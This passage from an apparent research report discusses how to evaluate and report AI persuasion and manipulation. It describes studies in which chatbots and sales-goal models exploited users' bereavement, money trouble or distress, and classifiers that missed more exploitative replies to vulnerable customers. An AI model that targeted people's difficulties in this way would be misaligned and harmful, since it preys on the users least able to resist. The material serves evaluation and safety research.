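Researchers can easily tell the two systems apart with matched pairs. If they send the same 100 requests from the bereaved user and from an otherwise identical user who isn't bereaved, system D's replies will differ in about 50 pairs, and in each of those the bereaved user will get the manipulative reply. System C's replies will differ in about two pairs, and either user could get the manipulative one.

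McNemar's test, which Akpinar and colleagues used, counts only the pairs in which the outcomes differ. If the profile made no difference, each of those pairs would be equally likely to go either way. The chance that k pairs all go the same way would then be 2 × 0.5ᵏ, so six such pairs are enough for significance at the 5% level. Fifteen requests would give an 85% chance of exposing system D. Even with a Bonferroni correction for testing all 50 profiles, 26 requests per profile would give an 84% chance.

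Replies can also differ by chance. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave models 433 questions in both Persian and English. Average accuracy was nearly the same in the two languages, but each model answered 13.6% to 19.6% of the questions correctly in only one of them. Differences of about this size could occur even if language had no effect. If a model had a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it would be right once and wrong once on 18% of questions asked twice in the same language (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Researchers should therefore also repeat each request with an unchanged profile to see how much replies vary by chance.

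It is sometimes fair to give users different replies. A good adviser would be more cautious about a risky investment with someone who can't pay the rent. Akpinar and colleagues avoided having to decide which differences were fair by asking factual questions, whose correct answers don't depend on who is asking. For advice, someone has to judge which reply serves that user better.

Whether an AI judge rates a reply as harmful can depend on whether it sees the user's profile. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the judge didn't count encouragement of milder habits, such as overspending, as harmful unless it knew that the user was gullible. Showing the judge the profile can help it catch this kind of harm, but it may then rate identical replies differently for different users. One solution is to have the judge rate each reply twice, once with each profile, which separates differences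 between the replies from differences in the judge's standard.

The most serious limitation is that researchers can find only the cues they think to vary. Researchers who compared gullible users with independent ones would have found nothing wrong with the chatbot that targeted people who liked red. Profiles from the model's own training data would help, but usually only the developer has them.

### Sales assistants and customers in difficulty

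Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, ran a matched-pair test on 15 models, including some much newer than the Llama model. They gave each model a hidden sales goal, as a company might when it puts an assistant on its website, and did not train the models on feedback.

For each of 540 everyday decisions, the researchers first recorded which of two options the model recommended when it had no goal, then told it to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher.

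The paired messages differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now." Two AI judges checked whether each reply used that sentence as a reason or pressure to choose the promoted option. The measure of targeting was:

τ = (rate with goal − rate without goal for vulnerable customers) − (rate with goal − rate without goal for the others)

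If the goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for the others, τ would be 18 − 8 = 10 percentage points.

In the nine open models, τ was 10.4 points for money trouble and 6.7 points for distress. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it was at least twice as large, at 21.6 and 19.4 points. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to faced no extra pressure, and those who knew little about the subject faced slightly less pressure than self-described experts. Of the 15 models, 12 exploited distress or money trouble.

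Two newer OpenAI models did not target customers who were short of money. GPT-6.1 Sol almost never promoted the hidden goal. GPT-5.4 mini promoted it in 31% of replies, but it was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than those who weren't. It advised one customer who was short of money against paying for the seat selection it was supposed to sell. Making models more capable therefore doesn't inevitably lead to targeting.

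The measure shows how often a model used someone's difficulties in its argument, not how often the model promoted the goal or whether customers would agree. A customer with money trouble might receive as many sales pitches as anyone else, but with different reasons. These arguments may also have little effect on behavior, since in Google DeepMind's experiments, instructions that produced many more manipulative cues made little difference to what people did.

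Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers to detect the exploitative replies. For the open models, the classifiers missed 15% to 29% of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers, depending on the vulnerability, compared with 8% to 16% of those to other customers. This may be because sympathy and exploitation use similar words. A company that relied on such a classifier to monitor replies would give the least protection to the customers who most need it.

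### Whether simulated users can stand in for people

A matched-pair test of a single reply needs only a realistic message from the user. Testing longer conversations requires someone to answer the chatbot, and measuring how effectively it persuades or deceives requires someone whose beliefs can change. Language models can simulate these users cheaply, but they may not respond as people do.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison between AI systems and people as targets of persuasion. The study used MakeMePay, a scenario OpenAI developed to test whether one AI system could talk another into handing over money. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% for GPT-4o. When a GPT-4o agent tried the same thing on people, 32.4% of the control group agreed to pay.

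This suggests that simulated users are too easy to persuade, but the evidence is limited. The control group had 133 people spread over three scenarios, so the 32.4% comes from around 40 people and has a margin of error of about 15 points. The 57% was also the highest rate OpenAI reported, not an average. People in the control group had just watched a video about AI, and their trust in AI fell afterwards, which may have made them more careful. But they knew no real money was involved, so real payments could be even rarer.

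The study's main purpose was to test LLMimic, a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model during its training. Across the three scenarios, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42% (p = 0.045). It seemed to reduce donations to charity as well as payments to the scammer, so it may make people harder to persuade in general rather than better at spotting manipulation.

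Even a simulator with the right average could be wrong about who is vulnerable. Akpinar and colleagues cite evidence that language models often portray members of socially subordinate groups as more alike than they are. Suppose 10% of lonely people would send money to a chatbot that asked for it. A model that always gave a lonely person's most typical response would refuse every time, so a test with 1,000 such simulated users would show no risk.

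Caricature causes the opposite error by exaggerating the differences between groups. If every simulated user described as gullible agrees to everything, the test will show a large vulnerable group that may not exist. The same simulator could make both errors, with too much variation between groups and too little within them.

To check a simulator, researchers would have to compare its responses, group by group, with those of real people who have the same profiles. Matching the overall rate wouldn't be enough. A simulator in which 32% of every group pays the scammer would match the average in the study by Fan and colleagues, even if nearly all the real people who paid belonged to one group.

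## What evaluation reports should contain

Simulated users limited what Anthropic could conclude in September 2026, when it tested whether a new model could run a covert influence campaign. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the model with different safeguards, is Anthropic's account of its tests. It reports that the model scored in the range for the higher of two risk levels, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because Claude had also played the people it was trying to influence.

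### What companies and governments publish now

A model reaches Tier 1, Anthropic's lower level, if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors. To reach Tier 2, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

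The test put a version of the model with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms. In one scenario the model tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tried to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Its median scores over eight attempts at the hardest level were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Claude Mythos 5. A median campaign score doesn't show how many simulated users changed their minds, or by how much. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 ranked Opus 5.5 slightly below Mythos 5.1 on its influence campaign test.

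Anthropic's tests on suicide and self-harm are closer to the problem of vulnerable users. Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.3% of single messages that posed a potential risk. In longer conversations, it responded appropriately only 60% of the time, with a margin of error of 14 points. The figure rose to 94% on Claude.ai, where Anthropic gives the model extra standing instructions. These scores measure the model's replies, not what happened to users, and they aren't broken down by type of user.

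In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, but it tests how its models treat people in difficulty. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests in which language models grade ChatGPT's replies on mental health and on unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra singles out one group of users, people under 18, and reports that the model applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently for them.

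Google DeepMind tests manipulation on people. It added harmful manipulation to its rules for severe risks in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse.

The company's main efficacy figures are the odds ratios described earlier. But according to *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), it has released the materials needed to repeat its study. Akbulut and colleagues also aim to release their data. If the data include each participant's position before and after the conversation, other researchers could calculate several of the measures proposed below without a new experiment.

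The AI Security Institute (AISI) study of political persuasion tested 19 models and focused on what makes AI persuasive, such as model size, training and personalisation. Gausen puts the persuasive effect of frontier models at 12 to 16 percentage points. In two of the studies described earlier, AISI researchers looked beyond the overall average. Hackenburg and colleagues compared results across 49 groups, and Kirk and colleagues counted how many people came to want a chatbot more while liking it less.

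### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess under the code. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

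The code describes the risk as a strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The code emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics.

Both imaginary systems could fit this description. With 100 million users, system B would move 4 million people by 50 points. System A would move all 100 million by 2 points, which could decide a close vote. Akbulut and colleagues note that minor harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. Evaluation reports should therefore include other measures alongside the average.

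Signatories to the code have to evaluate their models rigorously, compare the results with their own risk tiers, and send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The code doesn't prescribe particular statistics, so a company could probably comply without reporting how effects vary between people.

That could change as methods improve. The code's first commitment is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (quoted in METR, 2025), which the code defines as being at the forefront of research and governance, beyond best practice. If researchers routinely reported how effects vary between users, signatories would have a stronger reason to do the same.

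### A proposed reporting standard

The table lists seven things that a report on AI persuasion or manipulation should contain. Most of the methods already exist, but requiring developers to report all seven together is a new proposal.

| What to report | What already exists | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part, who was excluded and who dropped out | Common practice in research | Dropouts listed separately for each condition |
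| The average effect and its margin of error, with each group's standard deviation | Mills and colleagues use group sizes and standard deviations to pool trials | Publishing them for every persuasion test |
| Exceedance curves for the AI and control groups | Costello and colleagues give one point on such a curve, the share of people who moved at least 40 points | The whole curve for both groups |
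| The effect in the most affected band, measured on held-out data | The method of Chernozhukov and colleagues | Using it in safety reports |
| The smallest group and effect the study could detect | Standard sample-size calculations | Stating the result for small groups |
| An upper limit on rare severe outcomes | The rule of three from Eypasch and colleagues | Applying it to harm from persuasion |
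| The model's behaviour towards each user profile | Matched pairs, as in Akpinar and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues | Reporting the worst profile as well as the pooled rate |

Dropouts can matter as much as exclusions. Suppose 5% of the AI group quit before the final question, compared with 1% of the control group. The extra 4% is as large as the whole group that system B moves. If those are the people who found the conversation upsetting, the results leave out the participants the study most needed to measure.

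Readers need to know the smallest effect a test could detect to judge how reassuring its result is. Google DeepMind's earlier test of Gemini 3 Pro had 610 participants, so a group that made up 2% of the sample would have included about 12 people. The test could therefore have missed even a very large change in how the model affected that group.

Along with the limit on rare outcomes, a report should define the outcomes it counted and say how long researchers followed participants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

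Evaluation reports should show how the model behaves with each user profile, even if no user changes their mind. Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful in itself, because it tries to get around a person's reasoning. Developers already have much of what they need to test whether behaviour varies by profile. Anthropic checks for political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing perspectives on 150 topics. It could use the same approach with pairs of prompts that make the same request but describe different users.

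The profile with the worst result needs a second test, because one profile will usually look worst by chance even if the model treats them all the same. Suppose a model manipulates every kind of user 1% of the time, and researchers send it 100 requests with each of 50 profiles. There is about a 60% chance that at least one profile will show a rate of 4% or more. Sending new requests with the worst profile would show whether the difference is real.

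### Systems A and B under the standard

System A moves everyone by 2 points, while system B moves 4% of people by 50 points and the rest not at all. If researchers could see individual effects, they could summarise the two systems like this:

| True effect | System A | System B | What a real study can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 points | 2 points | A direct estimate |
| Share of people moved 20 points or more | 0% | 4% | A lower and an upper bound |
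| Mean of the most affected 5% | 2 points | 40 points | Usually a minimum |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.96 | Little without repeated conversations or strong assumptions |

The most affected 5% of 1,000 people is 50 people. For system B, these are the 40 people it moves and 10 it doesn't, so their mean is 2,000 points divided by 50 people, or 40 points.

The bounds on the share of people moved are as wide as in the earlier examples. With the same drift in people's answers, Fan and Park's method gives 0% to 55% for system A and 0.6% to 53% for system B. More participants wouldn't narrow either range.

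An exceedance curve is more informative to look at. It plots the share of people whose measured change is at least a given size, and it needs no assumptions about who would have changed anyway. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected numbers are:

| Measured rise of at least | Control group | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 252 | 297 | 282 |
| 20 points | 91 | 115 | 127 |
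| 30 points | 23 | 31 | 58 |
| 40 points | 4 | 6 | 34 |
| 50 points | Under 1 | Under 1 | 20 |

System A's curve is the control group's curve shifted by 2 points. System B's curve stays well above the control group's at large changes, which drift alone almost never produces.

Subtracting the control group's number doesn't show how many people the AI moved that far. For a rise of 20 points, the subtraction gives 24 people for system A, which moved nobody by 20 points. These people rose by 18 or 19 points through drift, and the AI's 2 points brought them to 20 or more. Researchers should publish both curves and leave the subtraction to readers who know what it means.

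Measuring the most affected 5% takes more care, because an average of the largest 5% of measured changes would be mostly drift. That average would be about 33 points for system A and 49 for system B, but it would also be 31 for the control group, which used no AI.

Using held-out data, from participants who played no part in training the model that ranks people, avoids this error. For system A, the effect in the top band would be about 2 points whatever traits researchers had recorded. For system B, it would depend on the traits:

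- If a questionnaire identified the 40 people perfectly, the top 5% would show an effect of about 40 points.
- If it recorded only whether people were over 75, the top 5% would show about 4 points.
- If it recorded nothing relevant, the top 5% would show about 2 points, the same as for system A.

No 5% of people can have a larger average effect than the 5% who are truly most affected. Apart from sampling error, the held-out figure is therefore a minimum for the average effect on that most affected 5%. The sampling error can be large, however. With 2,000 people in the held-out data, the top 5% would be 100 people, and system A's estimate would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

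The Gini coefficient is the hardest of these measures to estimate. Researchers could calculate it from the average effects of known groups, but this would usually make effects look more evenly spread than they are. Calculated from only the two age groups, system B's coefficient would be 0.20 instead of 0.96. The coefficient also loses its usual meaning when some people move away from the AI's position, because that meaning depends on nobody having a negative share.

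The coefficient works better for propensity, because researchers can count the manipulative replies in each conversation. In the earlier example, it would be 0 for the system that spread its manipulative cues evenly over 1,000 conversations and 0.96 for the one that concentrated them in 40. A company could calculate the coefficient from its test logs, but it should also report the counts, because rare events produce a high coefficient by chance.

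### Noise and selective reporting

These measures depend on a few extreme results, so they are unreliable in small studies. With 1,000 people per group, if 34 people with system B and 4 in the other group rose by at least 40 points, the difference would almost certainly be statistically significant. With 100 people per group, researchers would expect about three such people with system B, and the difference would be significant only about one time in ten.

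Evaluators should still publish the curve, with its margin of error, so that small studies can contribute to a pooled estimate later. A report based on 100 people per group should also say that the study could easily have missed system B.

Companies could also choose whichever measure makes their system look safest, which reporting the whole curve would prevent. For example, a company that owned system B could report only how many people rose by at least 10 points. On that measure, system B exceeds the control group by about 30 people and system A by about 45, so system B looks safer.

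The Gini coefficient is even easier to game. Suppose the company changes system B so that it also moves the other 96% of people by 10 points. The average effect rises from 2 to 11.6 points, but the coefficient falls from 0.96 to 0.13 because the effects are spread more evenly. Nobody is better off, and 96% of people are influenced more than before. A report should never give a measure of concentration without the average and the number of people badly affected.

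Preregistration would prevent some selective reporting, particularly if the company also commits to how it will act on the results. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's biology results improved with its new model, and complains that it was unclear how high a number would have crossed the next threshold. The same problem would arise with persuasion if a company published an exceedance curve without saying beforehand what would delay a release, because it could then call almost any curve acceptable.

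A common format would also help outsiders compare companies. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was. Such a comparison is difficult for persuasion when one company reports odds ratios, another reports campaign scores and a third grades replies.

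### When the average is enough

Exceedance curves would help to test whether persuasion moves most people by similar amounts, so even people who believe it does, and who may think much of this reporting is unnecessary, should welcome them. If that belief is right, the AI group's curve should look like the control group's, shifted by the average effect. Researchers already have the data, so drawing the curves takes almost no extra work.

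Other parts of the standard, such as recruiting extra members of small groups and following people for months, take more time and money. It seems reasonable to ask for these only where there is a particular reason for concern, and to ask for the easier items in every report.

A wider spread of outcomes in the AI group would be one reason to study a system more closely. It shouldn't be the only one, since the AI can affect users differently without changing the spread. The type of product should also count. A companion app or a financial adviser probably needs closer study than a coding assistant, even if their results in a short experiment look the same.

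If several large studies of different models found parallel curves and no differences between bands in held-out data, developers could reasonably go back to reporting only the average for the kind of conversation studied. They would still need to report each band for dangerous requests, where the same shift in inclination can lead many more people to act in one group than in another.

### Profiles that could become target lists

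A description of the people an AI system influences most would help both safety teams and scammers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* warns that terrorist groups could use AI to radicalise vulnerable people, and a good description would help those groups choose whom to target first.

Knowing who is most affected would help scammers more when the effects are more uneven. With system A, a list of the most affected people is worthless because everyone is affected equally. With system B, a scammer would find a susceptible person 4% of the time by choosing at random, but 80% of the time, or 20 times as often, with a perfect list of the most affected 5%. The objection is therefore strongest when applying the standard reveals the most.

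One answer is to publish how strongly the most affected users respond, but not the traits that identify them. A public report could state, for example, that the most affected 5% of participants moved at least 40 points, while the traits that predict this are shared only with people who need them to protect users. The EU code already provides a route for this, since the AI Office receives a fuller report than the public does. AISI or vetted researchers could also check the analysis.

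The trained model that predicts each person's susceptibility needs the most protection, because anyone with suitable data could use it to rank millions of people. Anthropic already allows only vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive safeguards. A developer could restrict access to a susceptibility model in a similar way. It should also keep the model from its own advertising and sales teams, who would have a commercial reason to use it.

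Secrecy also has drawbacks. People can't take precautions against a weakness they don't know about, and charities can't warn the people they support. Outsiders also have to trust that the company found what it reports. For broad predictors such as loneliness, which scammers already look for, publishing probably does more good than harm. Restricting publication is easier to justify when researchers discover an unexpected combination of traits that makes people much easier to influence.

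### Labels and stigma

Calling a group vulnerable can lead people, and possibly AI systems, to treat its members as incapable. In experiments by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, an older version of Claude often condescended to users whose biographies described them as less educated. If a company told its model that certain users were easily misled, the model might refuse their requests more often and give them worse answers.

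The labels would often be wrong as well as insulting. If system B moves 8% of people over 75, it has no effect on the other 92%. A label from one test also may not hold in the next. Biometric labels often changed with the algorithm, and the best predictors of persuasion so far depend on the issue discussed.

Reports can reduce the stigma by describing what the system did instead of what the people are like. For example, "The model used guilt in half of its replies when the user mentioned a bereavement" is less insulting than "Bereaved people are gullible" and shows developers what to fix. Describing the system's behavior also fits Luna's view that vulnerability comes and goes with circumstances.

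Where possible, developers should fix the behaviour for everyone. If a chatbot never uses guilt to keep people talking, developers don't need to identify which users are grieving. Storing a vulnerability label in a user's profile could make things worse, because Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on user feedback learned to target people based on cues in their profiles.

Reports should still name some groups, because the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities protects only certain groups and authorities need to know when a system affects one of them more than others. A report can name a group and also describe how much it overlaps with the people affected, for example by stating that most members were unaffected and that most affected people were outside the group.

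### Testing people who might come to harm

Researchers have the strongest reason to exclude the people a test most needs to protect. King writes that Google DeepMind is exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be more susceptible. Researchers can learn something in several ways without exposing people to serious harm, but each leaves a different gap in the evidence.

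Evaluators can use simulated users to test how a model behaves towards different user profiles without putting anyone at risk, but these tests can't show how real people would respond. Anthropic gives this as a reason for its inconclusive result, because its Tier 2 depends partly on whether a real person comes to trust the model and whether a change in belief lasts.

Researchers can test real people by replacing the dangerous outcome with a harmless substitute. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements, and Gressel and colleagues asked participants to install a harmless app. However, someone who would install a puzzle game for a new friend might still refuse to send them money. Researchers could make the substitutes progressively more demanding, while keeping them all safe, and report where people stop complying.

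Researchers could also study helpful persuasion, for example by having a chatbot try to persuade people in debt to see a free adviser. This would show whether people in debt are easier to persuade than others, and participants might benefit. But a person who follows good advice may still resist bad advice, so the result would measure susceptibility better than vulnerability.

With clinical partners, researchers can include people whom most studies screen out. A hospital might recruit 200 outpatients with bipolar disorder who are currently well, and have a clinician check each one before and after a conversation about a harmless choice. The study would stop if the rate of distress among participants exceeded a limit agreed in advance. If 2,000 other people took part in the same experiment, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 points between the patients and everyone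 else. The study wouldn't show how patients respond during a manic episode, when the risk is probably greatest.

All these experiments need a good debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check their understanding. Researchers could also measure beliefs again after the debriefing. This would show who still held the false belief, so that researchers could offer those people more help. It would also produce an exceedance curve for lasting changes, which matter more than temporary ones.

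Monitoring after release covers people whom no ethics committee would let researchers recruit. It doesn't expose anyone to additional manipulation, since people would use the product anyway, and the EU code already requires signatories to monitor their models and report serious incidents. But monitoring finds harm only after it has happened, and the cause is often unclear. Releasing a safer version to users in random order would help identify the cause.

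Experiments on people at high risk are probably easiest to defend when they test safeguards. Researchers can give everyone the ordinary product and add a safeguard for a random half, such as a limit on emotional appeals or a prompt to check with a friend before spending money. Unlike assigning some people to a more manipulative chatbot, this exposes no one to more manipulation than they would have faced without the study. If the safeguard helps the most affected band more than it helps other people, that is evidence about who was at risk.
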